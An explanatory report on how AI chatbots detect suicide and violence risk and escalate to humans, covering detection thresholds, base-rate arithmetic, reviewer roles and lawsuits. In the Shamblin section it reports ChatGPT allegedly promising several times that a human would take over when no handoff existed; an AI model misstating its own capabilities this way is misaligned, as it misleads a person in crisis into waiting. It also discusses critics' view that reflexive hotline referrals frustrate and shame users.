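# Human escalation pathways for AI systems that detect a crisis

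## What an escalation pathway is and who takes part in it

An escalation pathway is the process that brings in a human to deal with a crisis an AI system has detected. The crisis may be a risk of suicide or self-harm, or a threat to somebody else. The pathway begins when the system detects a sign of danger in what a person has typed or said. If it works, it ends with someone who can act, whether a crisis counsellor, a relative, an ambulance crew, or an employee of the operator (the company that makes the system available). Some pathways are just a telephone number on a screen, while others involve several people, some of whom never speak to the person in crisis.

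In the United States, crisis detection and referral have moved quickly from company policy into law. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, counts nearly a dozen states that now require operators of companion chatbots (roughly, chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship) to detect suicidal thoughts and connect users with crisis resources. The laws followed lawsuits alleging that minors had harmed themselves or died by suicide after interacting with chatbots.

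### One conversation, step by step

Dana, an invented user, is 24, lives in Ohio and has spent several weeks writing job applications with a general-purpose chatbot. One evening, after another rejection, she writes that she would not mind if she did not wake up tomorrow. Twenty minutes later, she writes that she is going to end her life tonight.

The first step is detection. Operators train the model that writes the replies to recognise distress, and they may also run a separate program that flags messages that look dangerous. A flag by itself alerts no one. Dana's second message is easy to recognise, but her first is harder. Hanson describes a test in which a user wrote of wondering about death lately, without mentioning a method or a time, and the model treated the remark as philosophy and gave no crisis resources.

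The AI system's reply comes next, and it is the only part of the pathway sure to reach Dana within seconds. A good reply acknowledges what she has said, keeps her talking, withholds anything that could help her hurt herself and encourages her to turn to other people. The quality of replies still depends on how plainly the user speaks. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases such as role-play about suicide.

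The reply may contain a referral, which shows Dana how to reach help but leaves her to make contact herself. ChatGPT's referrals vary by country. *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (THE Journal, 2025) lists the 988 line for the United States, Samaritans for the United Kingdom and findahelpline.com elsewhere. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research in which chatbots detected distress well but often failed to refer users to resources.

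Referral also has critics who think operators overuse it. The legal scholar Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh argue against broad liability for chatbot companies, partly because firms afraid of lawsuits will push the crisis number at any mention of distress. They write in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that this triggers shame and deepens hopelessness for some people, and frustrates those who already know the number and came to the chatbot for something else. This is a fair objection to sending Dana only a hotline number after her first message, but a much weaker objection to doing so after her second.

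A warm handoff is a live connection, which goes further than a referral. Dana stays connected until a human responder takes over, so she does not have to find her phone and start again with a stranger. A link that opens a text chat with a counsellor is between a referral and a warm handoff, because she still has to press it. All three depend on the crisis line having someone free to answer.

Meanwhile, the system may also have flagged the conversation to the operator. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such process, for a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend or relative in advance as a trusted contact. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. A small team of specially trained people then reviews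 the situation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

If the reviewers share the concern, the next step is third-party notification, which means telling someone other than the user. Dana's contact would get a brief email, text message or in-app notice that self-harm had come up in a worrying way, with a request to check in on her and a link to guidance, but no transcript. This would happen only if Dana had enrolled and the contact had accepted the invitation. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that the set-up may be hard for someone already in crisis. For teenagers, the alerts can go to parents who have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that ChatGPT moves anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its software estimates to be under 18, into a separate teen version. Other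 pathways may notify emergency services or the police.

Follow-up is the step that operators have described least. A person might check the next day whether Dana reached help, or the chatbot might treat her differently when she returns. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a version of the second that OpenAI has built. It uses "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only where a serious safety concern arises. If Dana came back on Thursday with a request that looked innocent on its own, the note could change how the model interpreted it, but it would not prompt a person to check on her.

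These steps don't have to happen in a fixed order, and a pathway can stop after any of them. Dana might see the 988 number on her screen in two seconds, speak to a counsellor in five minutes and get a call from her sister an hour later, or she might get only the number.

### The two humans in "human in the loop"

Proposals for safer chatbots often include a "human in the loop", which can mean two different jobs. A live responder talks with Dana. A human reviewer works for the operator, reads what Dana wrote and decides what the operator should do about it. Miers and Yeh are referring to responders when they cite research favouring a hybrid in which AI flags risk and trained people step in with support. Hanson also recommends a hybrid, but with reviewers who evaluate cases that the models may fail to detect.

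The difference matters when judging a pathway, because an operator can truthfully advertise human involvement even if nobody ever speaks to the user. For example, AB 1988, a California bill, would suspend the chatbot's replies after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a "human moderator" had reviewed the case. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in April 2026, defines the moderator as an employee or agent of the operator who reviews the user's statement and determines the course of action. The definition does not require clinical training or any exchange with the user, whom the bill would direct to 988 for human contact during the pause.

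Reviewers and responders also fail in different ways. Dana knows when a responder is slow because she is left on hold, but she can't tell when a reviewer is slow. Reviewers usually see only the conversations the software has flagged, so they can weed out false alarms but can't catch what it missed. To find the cases Hanson worries about, an operator would have to send reviewers some unflagged conversations too.

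That would mean more strangers reading private messages, though many people confide in a chatbot because they believe no human is there to judge them. Miers and Yeh stress that this belief makes users speak more candidly to a computer. Responders are less of a problem because Dana would know she was talking to one and could leave.

### Crisis lines and emergency services

A crisis line lets people talk with a trained counsellor. The US 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is free and confidential, and takes calls, texts and online chats around the clock. The counsellor listens, asks directly about suicidal thoughts, tries to ease the person's distress and works out with them how to get through the next few hours. Many people who make contact need no further help. People can use the line even if they are not in immediate danger of dying.

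Emergency services, which Americans reach on 911, send responders to a location. They are the right choice when someone has already been hurt or is about to be. Responders need an address, which a chatbot operator may not have. They can also act against the person's will, which a telephone counsellor cannot do. If a 988 counsellor believes a caller's life is in immediate danger and the two cannot agree on a way to keep the caller safe, the counsellor may ask for an emergency response. According to Miers and Yeh, 988 stresses that law enforcement is a last resort, but fear of law enforcement still keeps some people from calling.

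A pathway therefore has to tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that ChatGPT offers localised crisis resources to users in distress and directs people to seek emergency help in the most serious cases. Notifying a friend provides neither crisis resources nor emergency help. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system and cannot replace mental health care. Waiting an hour for review and then texting a friend who may be asleep would not be safe as the only plan for Dana's second message.

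### Levels of risk

Clinicians sort suicidal statements by what the person is thinking and how close they are to acting. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of interview questions, ranges from a wish to be dead to active suicidal thoughts with a specific plan and the intent to carry it out. Pathway designers tend to need the following distinctions.

| Level | What it means |
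|---|---|
| Passive thoughts | Wishing to be dead or not to wake up, without thinking of killing oneself |
| Active thoughts | Thinking of killing oneself, with or without a plan |
| Plan | Having worked out some of the details, such as when or where |
| Intent | Meaning to act on the thoughts |
| Imminent danger | Being likely to act within minutes or hours, or having already begun |

Dana's first message expresses passive thoughts. Her second states an intent and a time, which puts her in imminent danger, although she has mentioned no other details of a plan. So people don't always move through the levels one by one. A person can have a detailed plan and no present intent to use it, or can go from a vague wish to an attempt in one evening. Clinicians also ask about things such as earlier attempts and whether anyone else is in the house, which a chatbot may never learn unless the user volunteers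 them.

The levels determine whom a rule covers. AB 1988 would apply to statements that reasonably indicate an "intent or desire" to harm oneself or others, so it is doubtful whether Dana's first message would count. California's existing law requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation, which in the clinical sense includes passive thoughts.

When a user threatens someone else, the person at risk is not in the conversation. Suppose Dana had written that she was going to hurt her former manager. Calling 988 might still help her, but it would not warn the manager. An assessor would want to know whether the threat has a specific target, whether she can carry it out and how soon. The case for telling a third party without her consent is stronger than it is for self-harm, and the report would likely go to the police, whereas for self-harm it might go to a relative. A mistaken report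 could send police to the home of someone who was venting or writing fiction.

OpenAI has treated self-harm and harm to others differently. A September 2025 list in THE Journal paired self-harm with hotline referrals and reserved human review for potential harm to others. The Trusted Contact process of May 2026 added human review for self-harm cases. The company's community safety statement includes loss of access to its services as a sanction for planned violence. Cutting off a violent user takes away a tool, but it also ends a conversation in which the chatbot might have calmed the user down, and it doesn't warn the intended victim.

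### Which systems this concerns

People use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini for things like homework or a cover letter, and a crisis comes up in the middle of an unrelated task. Companion chatbots such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi offer friendship or romance, so sharing intimate details is part of using them. The two types overlap, and the California committee's analysis treats general-purpose models as possible companions because they can recall earlier chats and use emotional language. It also cites a report from Minnesota's attorney general in which roughly half of teenagers said they used companion chatbots, 11% of them daily.

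Mental health apps are designed for users to discuss distress, and some have clinicians on staff who can take a case. School monitoring tools scan what students write on school accounts or devices, even though the students have not turned to the software for help. The tools send flags to the vendor's reviewers or to school staff, who know the child's name and can usually find the child. This makes notification much easier than it is for a chatbot operator that has only an email address, but it also means that a false alarm is about a child the recipients can identify.

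### How many people show such signs

The best-known figures cover only ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies these percentages to 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. NPR still relied on the 2025 release when it reported in September 2026 that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

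The number could be too low or too high. It includes only people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, so someone who wrote only Dana's first message would be left out. But OpenAI also says its detection has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and with a condition this rare, even an accurate test can flag more people who are well than people who are not. The company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users' behaviour changed. The figure is based on what people type, and nobody has published how many of the people counted went on to harm themselves.

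The figure is only a rough order of magnitude, but volume on that scale limits what human review can do. Reading one conversation from each of those 1.2 million people would mean reviewing about 7,100 an hour, day and night. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. OpenAI's one-hour target covers only conversations that its software has already flagged as serious enough for a possible alert. With Trusted Contact, it covers only flagged conversations from adults who signed up beforehand.

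## Deciding what counts as a crisis and when to escalate

Before software can flag a conversation, the operator has to define which signs suggest a crisis and set a threshold, the level of risk at which the system takes a given step.

Defining a crisis as only a stated plan or intent keeps the number of flags down, but it leaves out many people a clinician would want to talk to. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes two lists of warning signs from an expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology. The first list has acute signs that call for immediate help, such as threatening suicide or talking about death. The second is broader and covers signs that someone should see a mental health professional, including hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep.

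Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses an even broader definition. Its detection software also picks up fiction centred on suicide, and its protocol adds users who want to help somebody else. This breadth is reasonable because the software only shows a banner with crisis resources, but it would be reckless if detection triggered a call to the police.

### How the software detects a crisis

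The simplest detector is a program that flags any message containing a word or phrase from a list. It is fast, cheap to run and easy to inspect. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, using text that 22 teenagers had typed on their phones. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries and marked 749, or 0.44%, as suicide-related. The team's list, which included teenage slang such as "kms" for "kill myself", caught 86% of those entries, and 57% of its flags were right. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, also caught 86%, but only 36% of its flags were right. The comparison favours the list a little, because the researchers had adapted it to this kind of text but gave the model only a few examples.

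Keyword lists don't account for context. "Missed the bus kms" and "thinking about kms" contain the same term, but only the second is worrying. AB 1988 would therefore require operators to use "contextual analysis" rather than keywords alone, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to score each piece of text. It can recognise wording that nobody thought to put on a list. The operator sets the score above which a message is flagged, and may set it too high or too low. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes content that got past the company's safeguards, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds in response.

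Classifiers that see one message at a time also miss what the user said earlier. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's classifier did not trigger, because nothing in those messages mentioned suicide.

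A large language model can read the whole conversation, including the part where the user explained the code. Stamatis and colleagues used one to audit 20,000 conversations with Slingshot AI's Ash, running it four times on each. Clinicians confirmed that 80 of the conversations it flagged contained suicidal or self-harm content that the classifier had missed. Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI.

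Reading every conversation this way is expensive, so some designs use two stages. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song and Escobar-Viera (2025) used a cheap classifier for the explicit cases and a language model for the rest. They report scores of 98% or more on two collections of posts, one mostly explicit and one entirely implicit. Everyday messages are harder to classify. When Bloom and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to pick out genuine, current, first-person statements from the entries their list had flagged, it found 65% of them, and only 34% of its picks were right. The second stage still helped. In one group of teenagers, those with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had 1.33 times the odds of a flagged entry with the list alone, and 2.70 times the odds with both stages.

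Some signs of a crisis become clear only over days. The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, but the company did not publish the baseline rates. Reviewers scored the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but imperfect, and an error could affect how the model interprets a user's next conversation.

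Waiting for more text makes detection more accurate, but the person may need help sooner. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test built on Chinese group chats, gave models the first 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or all of each conversation. The models were poor at recognising suicide attempts, the highest level of risk, until they had received most of the text. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* notes that suicidal thoughts can escalate to an attempt within minutes, so a detector that runs only when a conversation ends will be too late for some people.

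### The blind spot for passive and indirect statements

Language models now handle explicit statements of risk well. In Anthropic's tests, its late-2025 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer conversations, where the context built up gradually, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 78% of the time.

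The gap is wider when the user only hints. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which the DeepSeek-R1 model responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of implicit ones. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 short clinical cases, 20 at each of three risk levels. The model's responses contained more crisis resources and other safety elements as the risk rose, much as a clinician's would, but it missed the implied suicidality in an ambiguous case.

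Intermediate risk causes similar problems. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots were adequate at the extremes of risk but unreliable in between. In the largest study it covers, researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Experts had rated the questions from very low to very high risk, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues later repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.2 gave direct answers to almost none of the very-high-risk questions but to 56% of those one level below. Some of those questions have innocent uses, so a direct answer is not always wrong. But such a large difference between neighbouring levels suggests that the model reacts to the most blatant wording and much less to rising risk.

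The clearest evidence on gradual disclosure comes from an experiment by Peart and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. All nine used the same 21-message chat, in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks such as cooking or replying to a friend. The user also gives five cues, such as poor sleep, lost appetite and avoiding people. None amounts to a crisis alone, but together they should cause concern. One version put all five cues in the last message, and the other introduced them one at a time, with the fifth in the last message. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations and compared each model's final reply with the response the support workers expected.

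| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | Suggested any support, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

In eight of the nine scenarios, the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion to seek help, so GPT-5.5 met their standard in only 3% of the conversations with spread-out cues, even though it suggested support in 71% of them. But the workers hardly lowered their expectations when the cues were spread out, while four of the six models responded much more weakly. The researchers tested the models outside the consumer apps, with reasoning switched off. The apps add classifiers, memory and other instructions, so they might do better or worse.

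GPT-5.5's results also show how much a score depends on the test. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared 125 model configurations on simulated mental health conversations, and GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 98.96 out of 100. The simulated patients in K-Bench had come to talk about how they felt, whereas the Oxford user wanted something else done, and the model mostly did it. General assistants have many conversations like the Oxford one, so an operator that tests its detector only on conversations like those in K-Bench will overestimate how well it works.

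Passive suicidal thoughts fall into this blind spot. Dana's first message mentions no method or time. In Bloom and colleagues' data, about 11% of the suicide-related entries expressed passive thoughts in the first person, against 17% for active ones, so a detector that ignores passive thoughts would miss many people. Teenagers may be the most affected. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Crisis Text Line, describes indirect, ambiguous and gradual disclosure as typical of adolescents.

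Most of these studies grade the chatbot's reply, not whether a separate system would have flagged the crisis. A system can detect a crisis and still reply badly. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) told models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts. The models engaged more with the user, but their replies did not reliably become less risky. A response protocol written by clinicians did reduce the risk. Detection is therefore of limited use unless the system also has good instructions for what to do next.

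There is also no agreed right answer to train a detector on. Clinicians who rated K-Bench conversations agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, although they agreed on most other things. Models also have trouble rating severity. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, GPT-4 and Claude identified the main type of risk in every case, but their severity ratings matched people's least well for suicidality and self-harm. Recognising that a conversation is about suicide is easier than judging how serious the risk is, and most escalation decisions depend on how serious it is.

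Several states require "evidence-based methods" of detection, but Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. According to Zuromski and colleagues, there is almost no research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots.

### Why most flags can be false

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. The operator's reviewers care about its positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct.

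If 0.15% of users are in crisis, which is OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT, then 1,500 of every 1,000,000 users are in crisis. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 people it flags are in crisis.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
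| People in crisis flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other people flagged | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | about 12% | about 57% |
| People in crisis missed | 150 | 150 |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of people who are in crisis. When it is tiny, the false alarms in the second half of the denominator far outnumber the real cases, and specificity matters far more than sensitivity. In the example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lift the share of flags that are real only from 12% to 13%.

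The same pattern appears in real data. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing how the language model had classified them. Six of them, or 1%, contained suicidal or self-harm content. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, for a specificity of 99.2%. Despite this high specificity, only six of its 11 flags were correct. If the model worked equally well on a general chatbot where 0.15% of users were in crisis, about 15% of its flags would be correct. Its true sensitivity could also be much lower than 100%, because the sample had only six real cases. The researchers put the lower limit at 54%.

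Bloom and colleagues tried their word list on a younger, less troubled group, where only 0.06% of entries were suicide-related. The list's overall score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are right, fell from 0.68 to 0.40. An operator therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from a crisis service or a mental health app will hold for people asking about homework.

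Whether the percentages apply to people or to messages also matters. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If a detector had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for each message, about 4% of its flags would be correct at that rate. A heavy user who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent. In practice, errors cluster because a person who jokes about death tends to do it again, but the operator needs to know the flag rate per person before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

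All this assumes that everyone knows what a "real" case is. Bloom and colleagues' staff read 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one group and judged 53% of them to be about suicide. Of those, they estimated that 20% were jokes or exaggeration and that only 14.5% expressed genuine, current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour by the person typing. Multiplying 53% by 14.5% suggests that around 8% of the flagged entries came from someone who was actively suicidal. Others came from a worried friend, or were about a celebrity or a film. Flagging a worried friend's entry could still be useful, since the friend may need advice, but it would make no sense to send the friend an ambulance.

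### A different threshold for each step

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before acting, but will then miss more people in crisis. Suppose that raising specificity to 99.9% in the example lowered sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The system would wrongly flag only about 1,000 people, but it would miss 600 of the 1,500 in crisis. Missing that many may be acceptable if the response could badly hurt someone who is not in crisis, but not if the response is only to show a phone number.

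The threshold for each step can be calculated from the good it does if the person is in danger (*B*) and the harm it does if they are not (*C*). If *p* is the probability that they are in danger, the step is worth taking when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If a needed referral does 99 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm, the threshold is 1%. If an unneeded police visit does as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is 50%. A flag that is right 12% of the time therefore justifies the referral but not the visit.

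The ratios here are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but to do the calculation an operator has to state how much harm it thinks a mistake would do. *B* should include only the good that a step does beyond what a gentler one would have done. For example, if Dana would have called 988 herself, sending the police adds little benefit.

The resulting ladder might look like this:

| Step | Evidence needed | Harm if the flag is wrong |
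|---|---|---|
| A supportive question | Any hint, including passive thoughts or several small cues | A moment's awkwardness |
| A referral | A plausible sign of suicidal thoughts | Irritation, and for some people distress |
| An offer of a warm handoff | Active thoughts, or a request for help | Little for a user who declines; some of a counsellor's time for one who accepts |
| Human review | A plan, intent or a worsening pattern | A stranger reads a private conversation |
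| Notice to a chosen contact | A reviewer's judgement that the concern is serious | A disclosure that nobody can take back |
| Emergency services or police | Specific and imminent danger that gentler steps cannot resolve | Possible use of force, a forced hospital stay, lasting distrust |

Operators already do some of this. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI began to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which applies its safety guidelines more consistently. A user loses almost nothing if the switch was unnecessary. Anthropic's low threshold for its banner follows the same logic. *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, from Anthropic, explains that the banner may offer helplines or a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking. The user can ignore both.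 OpenAI's Trusted Contact is a higher level of escalation and requires more evidence, since a trained person has to confirm the concern before OpenAI notifies the contact.

The highest level of escalation needs such strict criteria because large services have so many users. A detector with 99.9% specificity that called the police directly would send them to about 1,000 people per million by mistake, or around 800,000 people for a service with 800 million weekly users.

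AB 1988 would require a warning and a referral after the first credible crisis expression and the pause after the second. Counting expressions is easy to audit, but repetition is a poor measure of severity. If Dana's first message did not qualify, her second would count as the first expression, and the bill would require only the warning and referral. Someone else might trigger the pause by sending two messages in three days that express a vague wish to hurt themselves. Escalation based on severity would let the system skip steps. After Dana's second message, the system should immediately give her crisis resources and offer a live responder while human review begins.

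### Asking the person first

The easiest way to make an uncertain flag more reliable is to ask the user directly. After Dana's first message, the chatbot could say that it sounds as if she is having a very hard time and ask whether she is thinking about killing herself. Talking to young people about suicide does not increase their risk of an attempt, and many of them welcome the conversation.

The answer helps considerably in identifying who is in crisis. Of the 11,335 flagged users, 1,350 are in crisis. If 80% of those in crisis and 5% of the others said yes when asked, about 1,580 people would say yes, and 68% of them would be in crisis, compared with 12% of all flagged users. These response rates are assumptions, but asking would be useful even if they were considerably worse.

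A chatbot can sound warm and recommend a helpline without finding out whether the person is safe. K-Bench scored how well models explored risk, meaning how far they sought the information needed to understand the person's situation, and models varied more on this than on almost anything else. Across the 125 configurations, exploration scores ranged from 22 to 93 and averaged 80, while clinical judgement scores averaged 99.8.

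*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) assessed OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model, with help from 43 therapists and trainees. As users gave more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, contrary to good clinical practice. A user who has just admitted something frightening may well take this as rejection. Judd examined only one model but cautiously suggests that others may behave the same way.

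In the example, 270 people in crisis would say no when asked, so a denial should lower the estimated risk but not rule out a crisis. Zuromski and colleagues mention reasons for saying no, including fear of hospitalisation, stigma and, for teenagers, fear that their parents will find out. If users learn that saying yes brings a call to their parents, more of them will say no. Even professionals who can ask in person often misjudge the danger. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

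The chatbot should not delay help to ask a question the person has already answered, as Dana does in her second message. It can still ask whether she is alone or has hurt herself, but it should give her the crisis line in the same reply.

### Who bears the cost of each kind of error

When a detector misses someone, that person and their family suffer nearly all the harm. The operator may later face a lawsuit, but only if somebody connects the death to the conversation. Passive statements make that connection less likely, because there may be no obvious message to point to. Hanson adds that missed cases distort the referral counts that many states require operators to report, so a weak detector can make it look as if few of a service's users are in trouble.

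The harm from false alarms is spread across more people. The user may lose privacy or, at the highest level of escalation, face the police. Reviewers spend time on the case, and crisis counsellors may answer an unnecessary contact while someone else waits. Future crises can also become harder to detect. Bloom and colleagues warn that young people who know about monitoring may adopt coded terms such as "sewerslide", say less or move to less closely watched platforms.

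Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, despite the chatbot's referrals, and some found the referral distressing. This supports Miers and Yeh's objection to overusing referrals and is a reason to ask a question first when the risk looks low. When the risk looks high, the interviews suggest that the system should do more to connect the user with help than give a phone number.

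Operators have an incentive to set a low threshold for showing a hotline banner, because it costs almost nothing and helps show that they responded. But human review costs money for every flag, so they also have an incentive to involve a person only rarely. The people who set the thresholds should therefore publish the share of flags that prove real at each step, along with an estimate of how many real cases are missed.

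Detection also reduces the privacy of people who are not in crisis. To find 1,350 people in crisis, the system in the example must analyse the conversations of a million people. Hanson points out that some state privacy laws protect conclusions about a person's mental state as health data, even if software inferred them.

The errors may also fall unevenly across groups. Bloom and colleagues' list flagged more language from girls, sexual and gender minority teenagers, White teenagers and younger participants, and the researchers could not tell whether these groups wrote about suicide more often or the list was biased. Men may be easier to miss. Peart and colleagues cite a US survey in which men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When researchers counted those alongside the standard symptoms, men and women met the criteria for depression at similar rates.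 A detector trained to detect sadness could miss a man who writes only that he is furious and drinking every night.

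## Why a system can flag danger without anyone being alerted

Even if the software correctly flags Dana's message that she is going to end her life tonight, no one will learn of it unless a rule connects the flag to an action that reaches a person. That person then needs both a reason and the authority to step in.

Almost all the public evidence about such failures concerns OpenAI, because lawsuits and press reports have exposed many ChatGPT conversations. The accounts of two suicides below are allegations from the families' court complaints. The evidence on the Tumbler Ridge shooting is stronger, because OpenAI has confirmed the main facts.

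### A chatbot with nobody to call

A language model produces text. It can do other things, such as search the web or send an email, only if the operator has given it a tool, meaning software that carries out the action when the model requests it. Without a tool for opening a case or reaching a counsellor, a model may recognise that Dana is in danger but can write only to Dana.

A system may also tell a user that help is coming when it isn't. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old recent graduate of Texas A&M University, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents, who are suing OpenAI, allege in *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Amended Complaint* (2026) that earlier that summer ChatGPT told him it was "letting a human take over from here", someone trained to support him. When he asked whether it could do that, ChatGPT allegedly replied that it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets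 real heavy".

The parents allege that ChatGPT repeated the promise on his last night. He had been talking with it for more than four hours when he began writing goodbye messages, and he sent at least eight. In five of its replies, ChatGPT allegedly promised that a human would step in, but none did. Only one of those five replies mentioned 988.

If this is accurate, OpenAI may have written a fixed message for a handoff it never built, or the model may have made up the sentence because it resembles what a helpline's chat service would write. ChatGPT's remark about an automatic message doesn't settle which happened, since models often describe their own workings wrongly. Indirect evidence suggests that no handoff existed. A month after the death, OpenAI was still describing plans to connect users with licensed professionals through ChatGPT, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI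 claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

A false promise of help can be worse than no promise, because someone who expects a counsellor to join the chat may wait instead of calling 988. An operator can easily prevent this by blocking any sentence that promises a human unless the system has confirmed a connection. Building a tool that makes the connection is harder. The tool should not let the model call the police directly, because of false alarms, but it could open a case for a human reviewer or offer the user a live responder.

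An alert could also have helped people who were already trying to reach Zane. In June 2025 his parents could not get hold of him and asked the police for a welfare check. Officers went to his apartment, and he told his parents by phone that he had had a good conversation with the officers. His family did not know that, according to the complaint, he had written to ChatGPT two weeks earlier that he had thought about a way out every day for about two months. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by one of the groups representing the family, describes the suit as part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court.

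### A hotline number as the only response

Operators train models to respond to signs of suicide risk by referring the person to a crisis line. If the person doesn't call and the pathway consists only of referrals, the model can only give the number again.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

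Even if OpenAI is right about the 100 referrals, the parents could also be right that nobody was alerted. OpenAI also told the court that Adam had said he repeatedly reached out to people, including people he trusted. The company offered this in its defence, but for a pathway designer it is a reason to escalate. A user's report that reaching out has not worked is good evidence that another referral will not work either.

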